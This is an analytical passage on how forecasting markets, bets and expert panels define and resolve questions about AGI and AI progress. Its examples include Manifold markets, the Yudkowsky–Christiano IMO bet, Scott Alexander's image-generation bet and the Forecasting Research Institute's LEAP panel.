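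Reeves defends creators who bet in their own markets by arguing that a creator's honesty matters more than whether he has a stake. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who he thinks would lean against his own side for fear of seeming biased. Reeves would rather trust an open creator with a bet than a disinterested one with vague criteria, and he admits that he creates markets mostly to bet in them. Another moderator, Gabrielle, had suggested a warning symbol for markets where the creator has a position.

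The argument is fair, but even an honest arbiter who has bet on no for years and defended that view in public may find the evidence for AGI less convincing than other people do. Reeves mentioned a way to measure this risk. If a critic set up a rival AGI market, people could bet on whether the two would resolve differently. The price would show how much traders thought the choice of arbiter mattered.

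Reeves had asked people not to trade until the definition was ready, but 40 had traded by about April 2025. A user called Primer, who said he was staying out of the market, made the simpler suggestion of using it only to work out the criteria, then cancelling it and starting a new one with the final text, perhaps with someone else in charge. Reeves disagreed because he thinks a market that is certain to be cancelled would be worse, and people could wait to trade until they were satisfied with the criteria.

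### "AGI When?" and its missing test

"AGI When?", the market Reeves first wanted to copy, belongs to one of Manifold's own accounts. It is much larger, with about 1,100 traders. Manifold says it resolves to the year when an AI system exists that is "capable of passing" a high-quality adversarial Turing test. For details, it refers to both Barnett's Metaculus question and the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, although only Barnett's question requires expert judges. A note that the criteria are "still in draft form" was still there in 2026.

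Read literally, "capable of passing" lets the arbiter decide that a model would pass without anyone holding a test. Several traders nevertheless assume that a test must take place. One asked when the tests were planned and how anyone could know that present-day AI would not pass already. Primer answered that he didn't think there were any plans, though another trader pointed out that Long Bets seems committed to organising a test by 2029. In 2026 a trader who had bet on an early date sold his shares after concluding that a resolution would require someone to organise the test and someone to build a leading model willing to deceive people. He thought only the second might take years.

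The headline date is also easy to misread. One trader noticed that it showed 2031 even though the years 2025 to 2029 had a combined probability of 62%, which puts the median in 2029 or earlier. Another explained that the headline is an average of the years weighted by probability. The last option, 2049, pulls this average up. Traders treat it as "2049 or later", so it includes the possibility that AGI never arrives or that nobody runs the test.

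The headline has since moved a great deal. Manifold showed 2046 at one point, and some time after February 2026 the figure was 2038. Suppose, to simplify, that all the probability is on either 2030 or 2049. With a share x on 2049, the average is

2030 + 19x

An average of 2046 then means that x is 84%, and an average of 2038 means 42%. The real probabilities are more spread out, but a small change in the weight of the last option still moves the headline average by years. The average could move the same way whether traders became more doubtful that anyone would run a test or more pessimistic about AI.

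The three definitions would often give different answers about the same machine:

| Case | RemNi's description | Reeves's market | "AGI When?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does any remote job well but refuses to pose as a human | Probably yes | Yes | No |
| Passes a two-hour Turing test but cannot learn from experience | No | Probably no | Yes |
| Matches humans at everything but is slower and costs more | Yes | No | Yes, if it can pass |
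| Matches humans but its developer keeps it secret | No, since nobody announced it | Yes, if there is enough evidence | Yes in principle |

Other markets depend on "AGI When?". Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible to everyone?* uses it as a reference, and its creator included a provision in case Manifold deletes or cancels it. A decision about the draft criteria would therefore affect people who never traded in "AGI When?".

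### Asking the users

Some creators avoid defining AGI by asking other users whether it has arrived. In Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?*, the creator promises to hold a poll at the start of each year about the previous year. The market resolves to the first year for which more than half of respondents answer yes. Manipulated results do not count, and the creator would openly consult the moderators about them. He explains that he leaves the definition to future voters because there are many proposed criteria for AGI and nobody knows which one people will converge on.

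When the poll about 2024 was due, the market's creator was taking a break from the site, so another user set it up for him. The market was still open then, so no earlier poll had produced a majority for AGI. It is unclear how the later votes went. Traders gave 2025 the highest chance of any single year, at 17%, but there were only five of them, so the prices are weak evidence.

Another Manifold market uses monthly polls on whether "weak AGI" exists, where "weak" means only that the system need not manipulate the physical world. Its creator considers polling more scientific than using criteria chosen by one person. When the market opened in 2024, a third of respondents thought weak AGI already existed, and the trend pointed to a majority in February 2025. A similar poll asks whether superintelligence exists. The market resolves yes if the first majority for superintelligence comes within about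 six months of the first majority for weak AGI. It also resolves yes if superintelligence gets a majority first, a contradictory result that the polls allow.

These polls measure how the people who choose to vote on Manifold use the word "AGI" at the time. The share of yes votes can rise because AI has improved, people have lowered their standards or different people have voted. If voters demand more with each advance, the share could fall while AI improves. What people call AGI is an interesting question in itself, but someone who wants to forecast what AI will be able to do cannot use the date of the first yes majority as an answer.

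Waiting for a first majority also makes an early resolution more likely. Suppose that 45% of users think AGI exists and that 50 users, picked at random, vote in each poll. The chance of a majority in any one poll is about 20%. With twelve monthly polls, the chance that at least one has a majority is

1 − 0.8¹² = 93%

In reality many of the same people would vote each month, so the figure would be lower. But a chance majority in one month is enough to resolve the question, and later polls cannot reverse it. Requiring a majority in two or three polls in a row would reduce the problem.

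A creator can also choose the voters. The creator of the Manifold market on whether Metaculus's general-AI question is too weak may do this if he can't decide himself. He would probably ask a couple of AI safety researchers he likes and resolve the market to the average of their probabilities. If that average were 60%, each yes share would pay 60% of its full value. The researchers should know more about AI than the average user, but so few people, chosen by the creator, may well share his views.

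### Moderators instead of a council

Manifold has no documented standing council or panel for AI questions, though users have discussed creating something similar. *Governing Ourselves*, a Manifold user's proposal for a government of the site, gives the example of a market called "Will AI be friendly in 2026?" that has no criteria and an inactive creator. Users would suggest ways to resolve it, such as polling ten recognised AI safety researchers or resolving yes if AI kills nobody that year. Traders would then bet on how satisfied the community would be with each suggestion, and the one with the highest forecast would win.

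One user objected that whoever has the most mana could push the forecasts wherever they liked. The proposal's supporter replied that such a person would lose the mana once a poll measured how satisfied people actually were. The critic then asked what would stop someone from manipulating the poll with fake accounts. Manifold has measures against fake accounts, but satisfaction is a questionable target even without them, because traders are likely to be most satisfied with the criteria that make them win.

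Manifold's guide for moderators lets them take over a market when its creator has not bet, commented or created any market for two weeks. If the answer is obvious, a moderator may resolve it. If it is unclear how to interpret the criteria, the moderators should first try to reach the creator, and may wait a couple of months. If that fails, three out of three moderators must agree that the facts favour one interpretation. Otherwise, the market resolves as N/A, which cancels it.

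This is the closest thing Manifold has to a panel, but the guide does not specify how the three moderators are chosen, require them to know anything about AI or to publish their reasons, or bar those who have bet on the outcome. In practice, decisions can be even less formal. After the creator of Manifold's *Will a sitting US President refuse to follow or ignore a Supreme Court ruling by 2032?* went missing, Gabrielle took ownership of the market and promised to clarify which actions would count. In RemNi's series, Reeves discussed the criteria privately with other moderators and Stralor made the edit, but it is unclear how many moderators agreed to it.

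Some creators name the moderators as a fallback in advance. In *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, Zvi Mowshowitz warns traders that his subjective judgment decides his personal markets and advises them to "know your judge". He reserves the right to hand a decision to the moderators, and he cannot take it back once he has done so. A trader who has read Mowshowitz for years can guess how he would decide, but would find it much harder to predict the decision of three unnamed moderators. If the market is about the 2040s, those moderators may not have joined the site yet.

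Requiring three moderators to agree also makes a cancellation quite likely. Suppose AGI has arguably arrived, and each moderator independently has an 80% chance of favouring yes and otherwise favours no. All three favour yes 51% of the time and no about 1% of the time, so they cancel the market in the remaining 48% of cases. Moderators who discussed the matter first would agree more often, but they are most likely to split over a concept as disputed as AGI.

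A cancellation returns everyone's mana and takes back any profit from selling early. Someone who bought shares for M20 in 2025 and sold them for M60 in 2026 could lose the M40 gain if the market is cancelled in 2040. One trader in RemNi's series opposed cancelling long-running markets for this reason. Because traders get their mana back after a cancellation, the price should reflect only the chance of a yes if the market isn't cancelled. In the example with three moderators, a yes share should therefore cost about 98% of its full value (0.512 / 0.520), even though a cancellation is almost as likely as a yes.

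## Bets decided by one named person

Some bettors name one person to decide the outcome, which avoids the uncertainty of unnamed moderators. They can then bet on AGI without agreeing on a definition, as long as both sides trust the arbiter. But they depend on that person's standards, and on the person still being willing and able to decide years later.

### Kokotajlo's bet on AGI by 2030

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, has a bet about AGI with a LessWrong author who writes as "self-embedded agent". The author paid Kokotajlo $1,000 at the start. Kokotajlo will pay back $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030; otherwise he keeps the money. Paying him first makes sense because someone who expects AGI soon may also expect money to matter less afterwards.

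The terms resemble a cheap loan. Repaying $1,100 after about eight years amounts to real interest of 1.2% a year, so Kokotajlo could have accepted even if he thought AGI by 2030 quite unlikely. Even ignoring interest available elsewhere, the lender needed at least a 91% chance of repayment (1,000/1,100) to break even. Unless the lender had other reasons to bet, they must have put the chance of AGI by 2030 below about 9%. One commenter who thought AGI by 2030 was about 50% likely did not feel strongly drawn to either side, although Kokotajlo's side was a bargain at that probability.

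The arbiter is Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher. As a guideline, AGI counts as having arrived if Kumar agrees on 6/7/2030 that "there is convincing evidence that there is an operational Artificial General Intelligence". (The date could mean 6 July or 7 June.) The lender left the decision to Kumar because AGI has a "know it when you see it vibe", but also listed some requirements. An AGI should:

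- equal or outperform any human in virtually all relevant domains, at least in theory, so that lacking a body need not disqualify it;
- turn vague instructions into tasks and solve them, if a human could;
- solve difficult open problems in mathematics that resemble nothing in its training data;
- withstand hostile questioning at least as well as people do;
- match or beat people at reasoning about causes and about what would have happened otherwise.

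Kumar's sentence requires evidence of AGI, so if a company built one and kept it secret, Kokotajlo would have to pay.

In the last item, the lender calls the list an incomplete "moving goalpost" and lets Kumar change it, because a better understanding of intelligence may show that some abilities are not essential to it. This could help either side, since Kumar might drop a requirement or decide that an ability he once found impressive proves little. The lender probably had the second case in mind, since they expected that AI would soon beat people at nearly all clearly defined tasks with plenty of data and still not be AGI.

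Kokotajlo agreed beforehand that the standard could be raised later, which people usually complain about when a sceptic does it after losing an argument. As a safeguard, his opponent is not the one who raises it. The outcome therefore depends both on AI and on what Kumar thinks intelligence is in 2030.

### When an arbiter changes his mind or drops out

Kumar's opinion on the chosen day decides the bet, whatever he thought when he agreed to serve. In an invented example, AI has a 30% chance of meeting his original standard in time. There is a 20% chance that he will adopt a stricter standard, which AI has a 10% chance of meeting, and a 10% chance that he will adopt a looser one, which AI has a 60% chance of meeting. The chance of a yes is then

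0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.29

The total is almost the same as it would be without any change of mind, but only because the errors nearly cancel. If every system that meets a stricter standard also meets the looser ones, the chance of a false no is 4% and the chance of a false yes is 3%. About one in ten yes rulings would be false by the standard the bettors originally had in mind.

The example assumes that the arbiter's changes of mind are unrelated to AI progress. In practice, he is most likely to reconsider his standard when AI is about to meet it. If he tends to raise it then, most of the errors will be rulings of "no" that should have been "yes". He could limit the problem by writing down in advance how he would judge hypothetical systems, as Reeves does for his Manifold market.

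The bet has no reserve arbiter. The bettors have agreed to renegotiate in good faith if something unforeseen happens. If Kumar withdrew in 2029, however, both bettors would know a great deal about the AI of the time and could probably tell which replacements would favour them. They have not agreed on what to do if they cannot agree on a replacement, and a deadlock would suit Kokotajlo because he already holds the money. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules avoid this problem by letting the Long Now Foundation fill any vacancy.

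Naming a reserve arbiter would be easy and would help a lot. If an arbiter has a 3% chance each year of dying, losing interest or becoming impossible to reach, the chance of losing them within eight years is 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%. With one equally reliable reserve, the chance of losing both is about 5%.

### The Olympiad bet between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on the risks of AI, looked for a near-term prediction on which they disagreed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt three problems in each of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem.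 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold.

Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credibility rather than money. Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold. One bit is a factor of two, and Yudkowsky had given the event twice Christiano's probability (16% against 8%), so someone who had trusted them equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won gold, the ratio would be 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor, and he would gain about an eighth of a bit. A commenter objected that a doubling was far too much for a question to which neither man had given much thought, and Christiano largely agreed.

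Yudkowsky and Christiano had also predicted slightly different things. They started from the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal that required developers to release their AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this rule could make the answer no even if the ability existed, so he forecast "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Christiano still required that someone build the AI before the contest. An AI finished in October 2025 that solved the July problems might satisfy Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's.

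Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* let other people bet on the result, and about 2,900 did. The market would resolve yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its creator, Manifold co-founder Austin Chen, promised to let them confer first but confirmed that one acknowledgment would be enough even if they disagreed.

This rule favours a yes in doubtful cases. If each man had a 30% chance of accepting a doubtful result, independently of the other, there would be a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²) that at least one accepted it. If the market had required both to accept it, the chance would have been 9%.

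### What traders thought would count

Early in 2025, two traders argued on Manifold about whether a new model could win by solving the 2024 problems. AdamK thought it could if OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen them. Eric Neyman replied that the developers had to build the AI before the contest in question. Christiano then said he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

Another trader worried about the deadline because solutions to the problems appear online almost immediately. A model released in December could have learned them, and its developer might claim to have filtered them out. He complained on Manifold that the market would depend on whether "two random people" considered the test fair. Another user replied that the two, Yudkowsky and Christiano, were not random people. The trader preferred a rival market with fixed rules, which required a published result within a month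 of the contest, the same time limits as for humans and no internet access.

Manifold opened a version of the market in its sweepstakes currency, which users could exchange for cash prizes, but closed it because the criteria were "not really good enough". The play-money market continued with the same criteria.

When a trader asked Yudkowsky whether he would rule on edge cases, he answered on Manifold that he and Christiano would probably work out who had won and, he hoped, explain it in enough detail for the market to use. Christiano went further. In a long comment posted before the 2025 problems came out, evidently by him, he explained how he would decide:

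- The AI must solve enough problems completely to win gold, without partial credit.
- It may generate many proofs but must choose one to submit for each problem.
- It has four and a half hours for each day's problems. If the developers don't disclose the time and the system seems to need a lot of computing, he will assume that it took longer.
- Before the contest, the developers must have written the software and chosen the settings, and the computers must exist. They may not make a hundred attempts and report the best.
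- A company may grade its own answers if its conclusion looks defensible. If there is serious doubt, he will resolve to his own probability that a contest jury would have awarded gold.

These rules left much less to his discretion. But they could not bind Yudkowsky, and Christiano accepted that a claim of victory based on an attempt late in 2025 would be "not crazy". He wrote that in that case the two had predicted different events, and the market would probably resolve yes.

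### The 2025 results

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad, without tools and under the same time limits as the students (Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025). Google DeepMind announced its own result two days later. Both models solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold (Mowshowitz, *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025). Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs and had to agree on each score, while the contest's own graders marked Google's.

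The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on results whose developers had not disclosed their methods in advance. He pointed out that a team of students could do far better with extra time, hints or a leader who submitted only their best answers. Christiano's rules covered time and repeated attempts but did not forbid general hints, which Google had given its model.

Neither model solved problem 6, which was the hardest under Christiano's definition. His 4% forecast for the hardest problem therefore turned out well, but his 8% forecast for gold turned out badly. Mowshowitz thought this left the result of the bet not entirely clear. But the market was only about gold, and a commenter under Christiano's post later reported that it resolved yes "with Paul confirming".

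Traders seem to have been predicting mainly AI performance. The market stood at 45% on 12 July and, according to another comment on Christiano's post, jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. The price would have moved less if traders had mostly doubted that Yudkowsky or Christiano would accept a good result. Such doubts may partly explain why the price stayed seven points below 100%.

Chen chose Yudkowsky and Christiano, so Yudkowsky could have settled the market alone, even though a yes would vindicate him. Christiano gave the confirmation, which was more convincing coming from him because he had given gold the lower probability. The creator of at least one other market, Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), planned to defer to Chen's market where possible. That market still resolved no, presumably because the public could not use either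 winning model.

### Alexander's bet on image generation

Scott Alexander made a $100 bet in June 2022 with Vitor, a commenter on his blog. They disagreed about compositionality, the ability to combine the parts of a description correctly. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but it might put the lipstick on the astronaut when the user asked for it on the fox. Alexander expected ordinary progress to solve this within months, while Vitor thought it would require something like a real understanding of the world.

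According to Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, they agreed to test the best available model on 1 June 2025 with prompts for five pictures:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its mouth;
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat;
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail;
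- a 3D image of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick;
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball.

The model would produce ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each had an image that was right in every detail. If he and Vitor disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would decide.

Allowing ten attempts per prompt made the test much easier. If a model draws each picture correctly one time in ten, and the attempts are independent, it has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one success on a prompt and about a 77% chance of succeeding on three or more of the five prompts. So Alexander could win with a model that usually failed, even though Vitor's argument was about whether models understood the prompts at all.

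In September 2022 Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had already won. He judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded on three of the five prompts, those with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. Another Google model, PARTI, got two prompts right and succeeded on a third only in the eleventh image.

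Many readers disagreed with Alexander's grading. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, had his professional labellers look at the pictures, and they accepted only the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, the robot did not look much like a farmer, and the ball was more orange than red. After this verdict, Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait, although the terms of the bet had not named Surge as a judge.

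The table shows how the grades changed with the model and the grader.

| Date | Model | Grader | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | A LessWrong user | 4 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
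| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | Alexander, with Gwern's approval | 5 of 5 |

In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a LessWrong user graded the images and rejected only the raven picture. Scott Alexander also rejected the fox picture because the fox had no lipstick, though he may have looked at different images.

In January 2024, Surge's second verdict also decided a question in Alexander's yearly forecasting contest about whether an AI would win the bet by the end of 2023. Traders on prediction markets had estimated a 62% chance that Edwin Chen would grant the win. They were largely predicting Chen's opinion, because people could already try the prompts in DALL-E 3. After he found only two of the pictures good enough, one trader said he was clearly an "asshole".

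By the time Imagen 3 might have won Alexander the bet, he could no longer reach Chen, whose company had become very successful. Alexander decided to let the bet run to its end. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT 4o drew all five pictures correctly on the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won".

The basketball looked slightly off-colour, but Gwern accepted it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. In 2022, Surge had counted an orange-looking ball against Imagen. This difference in judging did not affect the result, because Alexander would also have won with four pictures.

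The choice of grader greatly affected when the bet was won, but not who won it. AI passed the test in 2022 by Alexander's first grading, but by Surge's stricter standard it had still not passed in January 2024. A forecast of the date could therefore have been wrong by more than a year because of the grader alone, even though the task was far more specific than AGI.

The result didn't end the argument behind the bet either. Alexander gave ChatGPT 4o a harder prompt, about a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven, and it made mistakes. He thinks people and AI differ only in how complex a pattern they can handle, but someone on Vitor's side could take the mistakes as evidence that the model still doesn't understand.

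### Would Nick Bostrom say that AGI exists?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) and 89 experts made forecasts over four months. One question was called "Nick Bostrom Affirms Existence of AGI", after the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median probabilities that he would do so by three dates:

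| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts (five people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Only about 30 superforecasters and 15 experts answered this question.

A survey after the tournament included a direct question about AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median probability was 13% by 2070, lower than the 20.5% they gave for Bostrom's affirmation by 2050. They apparently expected that he might accept a system that fell short of the survey's definition.

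The formula for P(yes) gives a rough idea of how likely they thought this was. The chance of AGI by 2050 can be no higher than the 13% for 2070. Even if Bostrom were certain to affirm AGI once it existed, the chance f that he would affirm it without AGI in the survey's sense would have to satisfy

0.205 = 0.13 + f × 0.87

which gives f = 0.086, or about 9%. This is only a rough minimum, because 78 superforecasters answered the survey and the medians come from different groups. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy.

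Another question in the tournament used a list of tests like the one on Metaculus, including a two-hour Turing test and Montezuma's Revenge. The superforecasters' median date for that list was 2060. They seem to have expected Bostrom, as the arbiter, to demand more than the list did but less than the full replacement of human labour. Forecasters had to work out his standard from what he had said and written.

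Most of the arguments Hadshar reports are about AI, such as whether larger models will keep improving or whether wars will slow research. But one team listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" as a possible obstacle separate from building AGI. Another team used Bostrom's argument that people may be living in a simulation, and suggested that whoever runs the simulation might prevent humans from creating AGI.

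The tournament's incentives add a third possible target, which is other participants' forecasts. Because nobody can wait until 2100 to pay people, the long-run questions used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. The hope is that the truth is the best guide to other people's careful forecasts. But a participant who knew that the others expected Bostrom to be easy to convince had a reason to give a high number, even without sharing that view.

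The forecasts for 2100 can hardly be about Bostrom's opinion at that date, since he was born in 1973 and would be 127. The superforecasters' probability rises by 54 percentage points between 2050, when he would be 77, and 2100. If they had thought the question required a statement from him personally, they should have allowed for a good chance that he would die before AGI arrived. It seems more likely that they expected someone to answer in his place or treated his name as shorthand for AGI that a well-informed expert would recognise.

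## Panels of experts that decide forecasting questions

A forecast that reaches to 2100 should not depend on one living person, as the question about Nick Bostrom's opinion did. A panel can replace its members, so in principle it can outlast them. Two projects have set up standing panels for AI forecasts. The first seems to have become inactive within a few years. The second has more than three hundred members and has asked them to predict when most of them will agree that AGI exists.

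### The AI Forecasting Resolution Council

In 2019 Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber, who ran a small company called Parallel, started the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of AI researchers who would decide questions for any forecasting project that asked. Terraform and Goldhaber present it in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure* as one of three tools for forecasters, along with a dictionary of AI terms and a database of 76 questions with detailed resolution conditions.

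The founders wanted at least five members at first and perhaps twenty or more later. Members would need a technical background in AI, at the level of a PhD student or above, and some understanding of forecasting, including how a question's literal wording can differ from its intent. They would come from different organisations and branches of AI, meet about once a quarter and decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote, for a symbolic fee. Their identities would be public, but they would not have to explain their votes.

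A project that wanted a verdict filled in Parallel's *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request* form and heard within a week whether the council could take the question. The project had to supply the question's exact wording and show its forecasters the same wording. If there were too many requests, Parallel's staff chose among them. They could also write a briefing for the council members. This gave the staff some influence over the verdicts even though they had no vote, since a briefing that omitted an important result could mislead the council.

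The founders saw no limit to the number of members, because they could pick at random who would vote on each question. Random selection spreads the work and makes the judges harder to lobby, but it also adds chance to the result. Suppose 12 of 20 members would say yes. If all 20 voted, a yes would be certain, but if five picked at random voted, a majority would say yes only 70% of the time, so even forecasters who knew every member's opinion would be unsure of the result.

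### Four kinds of question for a panel

The founders described four kinds of question that fixed criteria handle badly. The first, the counterfactual question, asks what someone could have built. Their example is a forecast made in 2000 that by 2020 a program would play the board game Othello at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. By 2020 DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess and Go this way, and its design would very plausibly have worked for Othello too. But nobody had bothered to build a powerful Othello player, so strictly speaking the forecast was wrong. A careful forecaster in 2000 would have had to think mainly about which projects researchers would bother with, rather than the more interesting subject of how the technology would progress. The Atari game on Metaculus's weak-AGI list may raise the same problem.

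The founders proposed asking the council whether someone with 2020 technology and certain limited resources could have built the program. The council would say yes only if it was more than 95% confident. This avoids having to run the test, but the threshold is strict, and a council that was 90% sure would still have to say no.

Similarity questions arise when researchers move from one benchmark to another. The AI system OpenAI Five, for example, played the video game Dota 2. If later systems learn a new version of Dota, someone has to judge whether they are better than OpenAI Five. Without such a judgment, a forecaster has to predict which benchmarks researchers will keep using as well as how fast AI will improve.

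Other questions depend on how a term is defined, such as how much "hard-coded domain knowledge" a program contains, or how much reward shaping (points for intermediate steps and not only for winning) a system may receive and still be learning from first principles. Parallel's *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards* (2019) introduces the dictionary meant to help with such terms. Question writers would cite a numbered version, so that later changes to a definition would not affect their question. Parallel planned to add the council's verdicts to the dictionary, where they could guide later cases.

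Valuation questions ask directly for an opinion. The founders' example is "How plausible will IDA seem to this evaluator in 3 years?" IDA (iterated distillation and amplification) is a proposed way of training powerful AI systems to do what people want. Asking this question is an alternative to trying to list every experiment that would count for or against IDA.

This last kind invites people to forecast the evaluator instead of the world. The founders knew this and tried to address it by choosing evaluators carefully. Studying the subject itself should generally be easier and cheaper than studying the evaluator's opinions, and the evaluator's judgment should track something important. Picking members at random helps with the first condition, because forecasters gain little from learning one person's habits if someone else may end up deciding. It does not help if a whole field changes its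 mind together. For example, AI researchers might find IDA less plausible in three years simply because attention had moved elsewhere.

### What became of the council

Parallel launched the council as a trial, and its first round was to last about a year. It is unclear whether the members ever issued a verdict, and Parallel does not seem to have announced or explained an end to the project. Parallel meant to record the verdicts in the dictionary, but in 2025 the latest release was still v0.3.0, with a copyright date of 2019. The council therefore probably produced few or no public verdicts. It may have decided some private requests, which Parallel did not publish.

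Around 2023, researchers compiled a long list of AI questions for the funder Open Philanthropy and worded many of them in terms of a "resolution council". They used the phrase as a placeholder and explained that such questions would be easier to resolve if a council were willing to make the effort. They evidently did not think they could send their questions to Parallel's council.

Most of these questions ask for a council's best estimate of a number, whereas the founders had mainly discussed yes-or-no verdicts. Examples are the amount of computing used in the largest AI training run by various dates up to 2050, the share of a future year's GDP that goes to salaries, and how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI between 2024 and 2040. The compilers expected that China would probably not disclose its spending directly, so a question that depended on an official figure might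 never resolve, whereas a council could work from partial evidence.

One question on the list combines estimation with a counterfactual. It asks how much less computing researchers will need to match the best results of April 2023 on a large collection of benchmarks. If C₁ is the computing needed for a given score in 2023 and C₂ the computing needed for the same score later, the number of halvings is

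log₂(C₁ / C₂)

For example, a fall to one eighth of the original amount is three halvings. The answer is the average over all the benchmarks. Nobody is likely to repeat every old experiment with as few resources as possible, so the council would have to estimate the resources most of them would have needed.

The compilers also wanted to know how much risk of human extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first training run ten or a hundred times as large as GPT-4's. They thought that asking a council would partly defeat the purpose, because its members would not necessarily know more than the forecasters did. A panel can judge a finished AI system using evidence that the forecasters lacked, but when it judges the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened, it is only making another forecast.

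### The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the tournament with the Bostrom question, listed the judging of far-future questions among its research aims when it announced its founding. In June 2025 it launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers a survey about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public take the same surveys. The experts mainly make forecasts, but they also act as arbiters for some questions.

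The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of such a question from the eighth survey, held in April and May 2026. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. It also asked in which year this will happen, if it does. AGI here means a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

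- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Fixing the human standard at 2025 keeps the target from rising as professionals get better with the help of AI. The word "every" means that weakness in a single occupation would disqualify a system. Nobody could test a system in every occupation, so the panelists will have to generalise from the ones they know.

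A footnote in the same announcement describes the target differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version is harder in that it replaces the 90th percentile with the best human, but easier in that it has no cost limit and does not cover every occupation. Whoever puts the question to a future panel will have to specify which version applies.

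The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The chance of agreement by 2050 is only 40% (0.8 × 0.5), because the experts also see a 20% chance that no majority will form this century. So 2050 is not the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not. By the same reasoning, the chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% in about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between 2050 and 2065. These figures are rough because they multiply the medians of two separate answers.

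### Forecasting a verdict instead of an event

A panelist who answers the AGI question has to predict both what AI will be able to do and what the other panelists will think of it. The date to forecast is when the panel agrees that AGI has arrived, so if the panel takes three years to be convinced, a perfect forecast would be three years later than AGI itself.

FRI had trouble with a similar question in its first survey. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match at the end of 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the original report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that a share of panelists is not a probability. Bouchard later compared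 the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano in Iceland has erupted. A sensible answer is close to 0% or 100%, however unsure the forecaster is that the volcano will erupt.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how far the numbers can diverge. Suppose someone sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with a 90% chance if progress was rapid and a 20% chance if it was not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

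0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

She thinks a yes verdict is 13 percentage points more likely than the event, and false yeses make up more than two fifths of the probability she gives that verdict.

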